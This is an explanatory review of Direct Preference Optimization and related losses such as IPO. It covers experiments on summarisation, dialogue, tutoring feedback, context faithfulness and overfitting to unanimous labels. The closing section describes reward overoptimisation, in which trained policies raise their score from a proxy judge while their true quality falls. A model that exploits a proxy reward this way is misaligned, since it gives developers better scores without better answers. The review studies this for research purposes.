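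The labels matched the goal exactly here, so the experiment can't show what happens when they differ. It does confirm that DPO can recover a goal from pairs that express it perfectly. PPO with the true scores was optimising for the best possible trade-off between score and distance, which no method can exceed, so DPO could only beat it because PPO fell short of that optimum.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. People had labelled the pairs, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are). At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell a lot and DPO's fell less.

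Rafailov and colleagues also compared the two methods directly. People preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the preference is probably real but could be slight. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary 54% of the time when told to consider conciseness, but only 47% of the time when asked simply which summary was better. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it agreed better with people's.

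The third task in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the better of two final replies. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the preferred replies in the test set, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on them. It did about as well as drawing 128 replies from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment had no working RLHF baseline, because the public PPO model they tried never did better than Pythia without fine-tuning.

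The models trained on Reddit posts also summarised a set of news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This favours DPO, especially as PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts. But both models lost most comparisons, and without a win rate for the starting model we can't tell how much either kind of preference training helped with news.

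The summary and dialogue experiments are a better test than the film-review experiment because the people who labelled the pairs did not also score the results. But both the labels and the scores were opinions about which answer reads better, and neither measured whether a summary was faithful to the post. DPO's lead over PPO also does not hold in every comparison, and a later section covers those that PPO wins.

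### Research agents and peer review

Performance can be measured more reliably on questions with known answers. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful searches, then had it attempt each training task several times. A stronger language model scored the attempts for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. They paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, producing about 21,000 preference pairs.

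In tests on six public benchmarks, the agent succeeds if its answer matches the one that the benchmark's creators fixed in advance. A language model judges whether the answers match, but this leaves much less room for taste than choosing the better of two essays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text only) | 47.6 | 51.5 |
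| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

Some of these gains amount to only a few questions. DPO added four correct answers on the 103 questions in the text-only part of GAIA, and one on the 100 questions in XBench-DeepSearch. The result is credible because it is consistent. The score rose on all six benchmarks, and on both of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues tried with 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model.

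This is good evidence that labels from a model's judgement can move an agent towards a goal that someone else defined. It is weaker evidence for DPO in particular, because Zhou and colleagues compare the agent with its state before DPO, not with a copy fine-tuned further on the preferred attempts. Some of the gain could therefore come from extra training on good searches. It is also unclear from their table of rival systems how the gain compares with that from reinforcement learning on live searches, which added 7 to 16 points to the larger WebSailor-v2 on four of these benchmarks but very little to the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive.

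*RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a model to write criticism that authors can act on. Its labels rank reviewers' comments on conference submissions by how the authors responded. A comment that led to a revision ranks above one that led to a vague promise, which ranks above one that the authors argued against. GPT-5 sorted the authors' replies into five such categories, and its classifications matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

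Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 13,300 review comments and then applied DPO using 21,822 pairs. Each pair contained two comments on the same aspect of the same paper, such as its experiments or its writing. Three experienced reviewers rated the model's output on 50 papers from the following year's conference, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Fine-tuned only | With DPO | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
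| Actionability | 3.28 | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| Specificity | 4.01 | 4.08 | 4.04 |
| Groundedness in the paper | 4.16 | 4.30 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 4.70 | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| Helpfulness | 4.24 | 4.26 | 4.47 |

The labels come from authors' replies, while the scores come from reviewers who rated anonymised comments on different papers, so the measure is separate from the labels. The quality that the labels were meant to capture improved the most, and a small model scored higher than GPT-5 on it. But the improvement is modest, and DPO may not account for all of it, because the training loss also included a small term that rewarded imitation of the preferred comments. Authors' reactions are also an imperfect sign of a useful comment, because authors may promise changes for strategic reasons.

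Relevance barely changed, perhaps partly because it was already close to the top of the scale. The pairs also gave DPO little to learn about relevance, because both comments in every pair addressed the same paper and the same aspect.

### What the two answers must differ in

The claim that DPO improves contextual relevance depends on the pairs more than on the loss. Suppose that a developer's labellers like polite answers whatever the question. Let $t(y)$ be 1 if an answer is polite and 0 if it is blunt, and let the policy change in only one way, by favouring polite answers to every prompt:

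$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{c\,t(y)/\beta}$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of the change and $N(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The normalising term cancels in the margin, just as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO, and leaves

$$\text{margin} = c\,\big(t(y_w) - t(y_l)\big)$$

If the preferred answer is polite and the rejected one blunt in every pair, the margin is always $c$, and the loss approaches zero as $c$ grows. If 10% of the pairs are reversed, the best value of $c$ is about 2.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325. The trained model becomes more polite regardless of the prompt, but its answers are about as relevant as before.

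In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found what looks like a real case of this in models that answer questions about images. They trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. On a benchmark that penalises invented details, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The model trained with images had apparently learned only from the text of the pairs.

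Developers can rule out such shortcuts by making the context decide the label. Take two prompts, A and B, with a good answer to each, $a$ and $b$. For prompt A, label $a$ as preferred and $b$ as rejected, and for prompt B do the reverse. Suppose the policy changes in a way that ignores the prompt, so that the implicit reward of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by the same amount $d$ in both cases. The average loss on the two pairs is then

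$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big] \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

The minimum is at $d = 0$, where training starts, so learning politeness, length or any other trait of the answer alone can't lower the loss on these pairs. The loss can fall only if the policy treats the same answer differently under different prompts.

The mismatch also has to be hard to spot. If A is about tax law and B is about baking, the reference model would almost never give the baking answer to the tax question. The pair still starts at a loss of 0.693, like any other. With a β of 0.1, lowering the log-probability of the baking answer from −400 to −430 widens the margin by 3 and nearly eliminates the loss, without noticeably changing what the model writes.

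### Feedback written for another student's mistake

In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024) built pairs of this kind to train a mathematics tutor. Their data came from a learning platform where each multiple-choice question has three wrong options and a teacher has written feedback for each option. The model was given a question and a student's wrong answer, and had to write a short message that identified the mistake without giving away the solution.

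To build their first, conventional set of pairs, they collected the teacher's message and up to three messages from language models for each wrong answer. GPT-4 rated each message on five criteria. Incorrect messages scored zero, and the others were scored by how many criteria they met. The higher-scoring message in each pair became the preferred one.

For the second set, they kept the teacher's message as the preferred answer and used a teacher's message about a different mistake as the rejected one. Two of the three rejected messages came from the other wrong options of the same question, and one came from a random question. Messages about the same question often share numbers and vocabulary, so the model has to identify the student's mistake. Within a question, each message is preferred for its own wrong option and rejected for the other two. These pairs are therefore exactly balanced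 in the sense of the argument above, and a change that ignores the student's answer can't lower the average loss on them.

Scarlatos and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 rate its feedback on 852 wrong answers to unseen questions. The table shows the overall score and, for three of the criteria, the share of feedback messages that met each one.

| | Correct and relevant | Identifies the mistake | Encouraging tone | Overall score |
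|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on teachers' feedback | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| DPO, pairs rated by GPT-4 only | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DPO, with mismatched pairs added | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Teachers | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

In one question, Erica and Rebecca share marbles in the ratio 1/4 to 6/8, and the student has to compare Erica's share with Rebecca's. The right answer is a third as many, but the student chose twice as many. Without the mismatched pairs, the DPO model wrongly attributed this error to simplifying 6/8 to 1/2. With them, it correctly attributed the error to dividing one denominator by the other, which was also the teacher's diagnosis.

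GPT-4 both labelled the first set of pairs and scored the results, so the rise in the overall score from 0.49 to 0.65 could partly reflect GPT-4's biases. In a check on 80 messages, it agreed with human raters on correctness 77% of the time, and it tended to accept feedback that sounded convincing but misdiagnosed the error. The further gain from 0.70 to 0.77 in correct and relevant messages is more persuasive because GPT-4 did not label the mismatched pairs. Their labels follow from which mistake the teacher was writing about.

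When Scarlatos and colleagues added these mismatched pairs, DPO improved the quality on which the paired messages differed, but the encouraging tone became less common. This is probably because teachers wrote both messages in each pair, so the messages differed little in tone and the extra training did not reinforce an encouraging one.

Training can also make the context matter by keeping the answer fixed and changing the context, as Wang and colleagues did with images. They paired the original image with a crop that had lost much of the relevant detail, and trained the model to give the preferred answer a higher implicit reward with the original than with the crop. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several later methods that use the same kind of loss.

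With this change and an added term that stops the preferred answer from losing probability, Bunny scored 2.96 out of 6 on the benchmark of invented details, compared with 2.28 under ordinary DPO and 2.11 before training. The share of answers containing inventions fell from 56% under ordinary DPO to 42%. The model also mentioned fewer of the objects in an image on another benchmark, 67%, down from 74%. Because the two changes were made together, the image pairs may not account for the whole improvement.

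The proof that DPO shares an optimum with RLHF doesn't cover a loss that compares different contexts, a problem Wang and colleagues don't discuss. Two images make two different prompts, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms no longer cancel. Mismatched answers avoid this problem because the prompt stays the same within each pair.

### Faithfulness to a supplied passage

The largest measured gains in the use of context come from *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted models to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training, which matters when documents are newer than the training data. They created such conflicts by altering facts in generated passages. For example, one passage describes the Indian film *Gully Boy* as American, and the question asks for the currency of the film's country of origin. The preferred answer is the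 US dollar, which follows from the passage, and the rejected answer is the Indian rupee, which matches the original fact.

The construction of each pair fixes its label, and a test answer counts as faithful if it contains the answer that the passage supports, so neither labelling nor scoring involves a judge. On single-step questions, DPO raised the share of faithful answers from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama 2 7B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2 7B. The improvement carried over to Natural Questions, an existing dataset whose passages can be altered with a method devised by other researchers, where Llama 2 rose from 50.8% to 88.9%. All four models that Bi and colleagues trained also improved on MQuAKE, a test that states a changed fact in the prompt and asks a question that depends on it.

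The rise in faithful answers shows that the models used the passage. Every preferred answer in these pairs is false in the real world and every rejected answer is true, so a policy could lower the loss without reading the passage, by learning to avoid whatever it remembers. But that policy would have no way to select the false answer given in the passage. Training also did not make the models favour false statements in general. On TruthfulQA, which asks models to pick out true statements without any passage, accuracy changed by no more than about one point on average, although Llama 2 lost about two points on one of the three measures.

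The models learned something narrower than contextual relevance. In these tests the passage always contains the desired answer, so a model that follows every passage gets a perfect score. A useful assistant must also detect when a passage is unreliable or irrelevant to the question, and neither the pairs nor the main tests cover that. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated the method on ordinary retrieval.

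A prompt achieved part of the same effect without training. When Bi and colleagues presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", Llama 2's share of faithful answers rose from 61.5% to 77.3%. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the prompt raised the share from 45.4% to 52.0%, while DPO raised it to 54.3%. The gap was much larger for Qwen2, which scored 61.2% with DPO and 43.3% with the prompt.

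### Separating DPO from the pairs

A model might improve after DPO simply because it has seen good answers. One way to check is to fine-tune the same model to imitate only the preferred answers. Rafailov and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries and found no significant improvement over the starting model. Two later studies compared DPO with this kind of fine-tuning on tasks with more objective measures.

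In *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhang, Du and colleagues had a model solve problems by proposing ten candidate thoughts at each step, rating them and searching for the best path. Thoughts on the chosen path became preferred answers, and the alternatives at the same step became rejected ones. The labels came from the model's own ratings, but they measured accuracy on seven datasets of questions, factual claims and arithmetic problems.

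Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested a harder case, in which even the preferred answers were poor. They filtered a public preference dataset to remove every answer from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained two Llama 3 models on the rest. They evaluated the trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

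| | Before | Fine-tuned on preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, average of three models | 40.8 | 42.4 | 45.1 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Bi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, single-step questions | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |

The result in the last row is the most dramatic but the least trustworthy. Fine-tuning changed each of Llama 2's main faithfulness scores by less than two points, which is surprisingly little for training on exactly the kind of answer that the test rewards. Bi and colleagues don't report the settings of that run, and the training may have been too weak. A method can also beat fine-tuning and still be worse than no training, because fine-tuning sometimes lowers scores. In *Stable-RAG* (2026), which concerns answering questions from retrieved documents, ordinary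 fine-tuning lowered the average score of Llama 3 8B from 45.7 to 42.1.

The results of Zhang and colleagues and Geng and colleagues are more convincing, because DPO beat both the fine-tuned model and the original. They suggest that the rejected answers carry useful information. The gradient helps to explain DPO's advantage. Fine-tuning makes everything about the preferred answer more probable, including its flaws. DPO subtracts the gradient for the rejected answer, so whatever the two answers have in common tends to cancel. If both come from weak models and share the same faults, the model can learn what made one better without learning the faults.

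The same cancellation can remove things worth learning. Zhang and colleagues point out that when two solutions share an opening $p$ and then diverge into $w$ and $l$, the log-probability of the opening appears in both terms:

$$\big[\log\pi_\theta(p \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(w \mid x,p)\big] - \big[\log\pi_\theta(p \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(l \mid x,p)\big]$$

DPO therefore gives no direct training signal for the shared opening, even if that opening contains the crucial step. In one of their datasets, shared openings made up 28% of the text. DPO on pairs of complete solutions, instead of pairs of single steps, did worse there than fine-tuning on the chosen solutions. The algorithm and the source of the solutions were the same, so whether DPO was worth using depended on how the pairs were constructed.

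Geng and colleagues tested the role of the contrast between preferred and rejected answers by reversing it. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they swapped the labels, the score fell to 63.2 instead. These differences are small, but the gain is notable because the preferred answers were no better than what the model could already write, and the labels were based only on which model wrote each answer.

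The idea also worked at a larger scale. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues started from the same partly trained 8-billion-parameter model, but used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one as rejected. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks. They found that the preferred answers only had to be roughly as good as the model's own. Beyond that point, the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers mattered most.

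Learning from the contrast between two answers can push a model far past the preferred one. Geng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately trivial goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six. They trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Whether DPO followed the goal depends on whether the goal was to write as many headings as possible or to match the preferred answers, which fine-tuning did much more closely.

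## Overfitting to unanimous and scarce labels

In the heading experiment, every label favoured the answer with more headings, and DPO overshot badly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect DPO to overshoot when labels are unanimous. The argument concerns the optimum of the loss, the policy that training would approach if it ran forever.

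### Why β stops working

Suppose that a share $p$ of labellers prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Put this difference into the formula for the best policy, and the two answers end up in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

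If 80% of labellers prefer $y$, the odds are 4 to 1, and a large β keeps the policy near the reference model by bringing the factor $4^{1/\beta}$ close to 1. If all of them prefer $y$, the odds are infinite, and the factor is infinite for every β. The best policy then never generates $y'$, however likely $y'$ was under the reference model.

The table shows how often the best policy writes the favoured answer when the reference model gives both answers a 50% chance.

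| Share of labels for the favoured answer | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | over 99.9% | 80% | 53% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99% | 61% |
| 99.99% | over 99.9% | 99.99% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens as the labels approach agreement, and it has no effect once they agree completely. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the log-odds scale, where a small change near certainty counts as much as a large change near an even split. Going from 50% to 73% adds one point to the score difference, as does going from 99% to 99.6%.

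### Too few labels to disagree

Few preferences are unanimous, but a small sample of labels can easily make them look that way. Azar and colleagues consider an answer that 80% of people prefer. A single label is always unanimous, and has a 20% chance of favouring the less popular answer. With three independent labels, the chance that all three favour the more popular answer is $0.8^3$, or 51%. It takes 14 labels to bring that chance below 5%.

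Single labels are common. According to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), one annotator marked the better answer in each pair of the Reddit summaries and dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give a different picture, in which several people usually judge each pair. But they add that developers then reduce the votes to one label. In a dataset built from Reddit votes, a comment with 15 votes counts as better than one with 14, and DPO treats that pair exactly like one with 101 votes against 9. (Using the vote counts would give DPO a finite target, and a later section covers such corrections.)

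*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that in the single-label case, if every answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, the DPO loss approaches its minimum only as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer grows to infinity. This holds for any β, which affects only how fast training moves towards that point.

Whether an answer's best score is finite depends on how wins and losses connect the answers. Unanimous labels on a pair are neither necessary nor sufficient for the score to be infinite. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, raising A's score always lowers the loss, so A's score rises without limit. If C beats A instead, each answer has one win and one loss, and the best scores are finite even though every pair has only one label.

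### Why RLHF may suffer less

In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model learns from the same labels with the same loss. A unanimous label therefore makes the gap between the two responses' scores grow without limit. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided that the best-fitting scores are finite.

In practice, reward models underfit unanimous labels, because developers regularise them and no real training run produces infinite scores. Suppose the reward model stops with the two scores 3 points apart, so that it predicts a 95% preference where the labels show 100%. With a finite gap, a larger β again keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If the reference model gives both answers an equal chance, the best policy for this reward writes the favoured answer 95% of the time at a β of 1 and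 57% of the time at a β of 10.

A DPO run that stopped at a margin of 3 would give the same two probabilities. The incomplete fit is therefore what protects RLHF here, and a developer could in principle arrange the same in DPO. In practice, an RLHF developer can stop training the reward model when it predicts new labels best, and then choose separately how far the policy should move. In DPO the policy is the reward model, so each improvement in the fit also moves the policy.

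This advantage depends on regularising the reward model well, because an overfitted reward model would train the policy on exaggerated scores. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes a remedy for overfitting in explicit reward models, which is a particular danger for answers that labellers seldom compared.

### How IPO sets a finite target

Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which keeps the simplicity of DPO but removes the infinite target. They start from a general objective:

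$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the answers in the training pairs, and $\Psi$ is a function that turns a preference probability into a reward. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, DPO and RLHF share the same optimum. The log-odds have no upper limit, which is the source of the overfitting. IPO, named after the identity function, instead sets $\Psi(p) = p$, so the reward can't exceed 1.

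Now write $g(y)$ for the chance that $y$ beats a random answer from $\mu$. The objective has the same form as in RLHF, with $g$ as the reward, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$. Next, define the shift in the balance between two answers relative to the reference model, which is the DPO margin divided by β:

$$h_\pi(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}$$

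At the optimum this shift equals $\big(g(y)-g(y')\big)/\beta$. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the shift is never more than $1/\beta$.

Nobody knows $g$, so the last step replaces it with the recorded labels. Let $I$ be 1 if $y$ won the comparison and 0 if it lost, and minimise the average of $(h_\pi - I/\beta)^2$. If both answers are independent draws from $\mu$, the average label of each answer over its random opponents is $g$, and Azar and colleagues prove that the minimum is the same. Each pair can enter the sum in both orders, once with a target of $1/\beta$ and once, reversed, with a target of 0:

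$$\Big(h_\pi - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + h_\pi^2 \;=\; 2\Big(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\beta^2}$$

The final term doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

IPO's target for every pair is a DPO margin of one half. Below the target, the gradient widens the gap between the answers, as in DPO, but above it the gradient narrows the gap. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) treats the two methods as one family, with a logistic loss for DPO and a squared loss for IPO. Its version of IPO sets the target shift at $1/\beta$ instead of $1/(2\beta)$, so copying a value of β from one formula to the other doubles or halves that shift.

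Take two answers that are equally likely under both $\mu$ and the reference model, with a unanimous preference for the first and a β of 1. Half the time the first answer meets a copy of itself, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and half the time it meets the second answer and always wins, so $g$ is 0.75. For the second answer, $g$ is 0.25. The best policy therefore writes the first answer with probability

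$$\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75}+e^{0.25}} = \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$$

DPO pushes the probability of the preferred response towards 1 on the same data. With IPO, the developer can use β to control that probability, which is 99% at a β of 0.1 and 51% at a β of 10.

Comparing DPO and IPO at the same β exaggerates the difference between them. When 80% of labellers prefer the first answer and β is 1, DPO gives that answer a probability of 80%, while IPO gives it only 57%. IPO needs a β of about 0.22 to reach 80%. With that setting, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 91% when the labels are unanimous, compared with 100% for DPO.

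IPO also has a more predictable optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that this optimum has an explicit formula, while the DPO optimum is in general only the solution of an equation. But the derivation of the IPO loss assumes that both answers come independently from the same distribution. The pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 don't meet this condition, because their preferred and rejected answers come from different models. A developer can still minimise the loss on such pairs, but the proof no longer connects the result to the average chance of winning.

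### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a few possible answers, each with its own parameter. In the first test, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put nearly all the probability on A at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when β was larger. At a β of 1, IPO's loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

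Their second test concerned an answer, C, that never wins. They report that DPO reduced C's probability to zero regardless of β, while with IPO the reduction depended on β. The dataset as printed can't have produced this result, because it compares only A and B, so neither loss would change C's parameter. Presumably C lost at least one comparison in the data they actually used.

An appendix describes a larger test with 1,000 equally good answers and 1,000 random comparisons decided by coin flips. Each answer appears twice on average, so by chance about 230 answers win every comparison they appear in and about 230 lose every one. DPO overfitted to these chance results, pushing some losing answers down to a probability of about $e^{-57}$, and raising β hardly helped. IPO also failed at a small β but came close to the uniform policy at a large one. In a version with 100 answers, both methods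 approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew to 1,000, and IPO needed far fewer comparisons.

These tests confirm that, when labels are scarce, β controls how far IPO moves from the reference policy but has little effect on DPO. They are less informative about which method finds better answers, because when all the answers are equally good, the ideal policy is the reference policy, and the method that stays closer to it will do better.

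Only one test could show IPO choosing a better answer than DPO. Among four answers, the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beat the second 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. At a β of 0.1, IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO chose the first. Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the lopsided 99%, but their explanation looks incomplete. If all pairs are equally common, minimising the DPO loss makes each answer's predicted total of wins match its actual total, so the answer with the most wins ranks highest. The fourth answer wins 2.25 comparisons out of three on average and the first only 1.49. DPO's choice therefore probably came from an uneven sample or unfinished training.

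### Whether a language model gets that far

The best reason to doubt that the argument applies to language models is that they don't have a separate parameter for each answer. A trait shared by many pairs can therefore have plenty of labels even if each pair has few. Suppose that people prefer the more concise summary 80% of the time, and a developer collects one label for each of 1,000 news reports. With separate parameters, all 1,000 pairs are unanimous and have infinite targets. But if the model can only become more or less concise overall, 800 labels favour concision and 200 oppose it, so the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, which matches the 80% preference.

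But a large model, with far more parameters than there are preference pairs, can learn the general preference for concision and also memorise the 200 reports that were exceptions. Memorising them lowers the loss further. Once the model fits every label, widening the margins lowers the loss on every pair, so the optimum is again infinite.

How close training comes to that optimum depends on how long it lasts. The weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, so progress slows. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, and log-probability gradients that stay about the same size, reaching a margin of 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as reaching a margin of 3. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, rescales small gradients and so slows less. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse a limited number of training steps because they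 consider this closer to how developers train language models than analysing the final optimum.

Early stopping is a form of regularisation. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that, with plain gradient descent, it effectively limits how far the parameters can move from their starting values. Azar and colleagues accept that it can curb the overfitting. β matters again in a short training run because it affects how fast the policy drifts.

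But the training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. Widening a margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007, yet at a β of 0.1 it shifts the relative log-probability of the two answers by another 50. The whole dataset also shares one stopping point. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* finds that, in a simplified model of language, training goes wrong sooner on pairs with similar answers, so stopping early enough for those pairs can leave the others underfitted.

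So a normal DPO run moves towards the infinite optimum but ends well short of it. Experiments have to show whether it moves far enough to make the answers worse.

### What IPO gives up

Some preferences are certain, or should be. If every labeller rejects the unfaithful bridge summary, the developer probably wants a model that never writes it. The unfaithful summary leads by 4 points under the reference model, and at a β of 0.1, IPO's target is a shift of 5 points towards the cautious summary. That makes the cautious summary about 2.7 times as likely as the unfaithful one. If these are the only two summaries, the model still writes the unfaithful one 27% of the time.

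More labels don't help, because a thousand unanimous labels give the same target as one. Lowering β to 0.05 does help, increasing the shift to 10 points and reducing the unfaithful summary's probability to about 0.25%. But the same β applies to every pair, so the policy also moves twice as far on pairs whose single label was nearly random.

With a larger β, IPO can fit a pair perfectly and still leave the worse answer more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability more than $1/(2\beta)$ above that of the preferred answer. For the bridge summaries, it happens at any β above 0.125. DPO has no such limit on a unanimous pair, since its margin keeps growing until it outweighs the reference model's gap between the two answers.

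IPO also largely ignores differences between low failure rates. Suppose one answer beats a standard alternative 99% of the time and another beats it 99.99% of the time. Their rewards differ by 4.6 points under DPO and by less than 0.01 under IPO. If the first answer's 1% of losses are cases where someone noticed a dangerous mistake, a developer may well want DPO's steeper scale.

Recent comparisons suggest that careful tuning removes most of the performance difference between losses such as DPO and IPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared the best results from each method after trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. On 500 Reddit posts, summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat the reference summaries 91.2% of the time after DPO and 91.4% after IPO. On ArenaHard, a benchmark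 of general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.0 with DPO and 19.1 with IPO, with a margin of error of nearly two points.

We would expect this if overfitting to unanimous labels is real but avoidable, because choosing the best settings also discards the runs in which DPO overfitted. A bounded target should matter more to developers who can't search for the best settings or who train for too long. Agarwal and colleagues found that their IPO summariser stayed stable with further training while the DPO one collapsed, as the next section discusses.

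## Better fit to the labels without better answers

A policy can get better at predicting which answers people prefer while its own answers get worse. Researchers first measured this in RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When a policy was optimised against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell. More labels reduced this overoptimisation.

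It wasn't obvious that DPO would have the same problem, because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimisation in models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), 63 combinations in all. The SLiC loss is $\max(0,\,1-\text{margin})$, so a pair stops affecting training once its margin reaches 1. Each run made one pass, or epoch, through 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with the reference summaries.

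Under all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as it moved further. When β was small, most runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch. At 128 pairs per update, that quarter is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 150. The models had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure to the same labels can't explain the decline.

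With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a small difference between two checkpoints could be due to chance. The pattern is convincing because it recurs across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues trained a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on dialogues.

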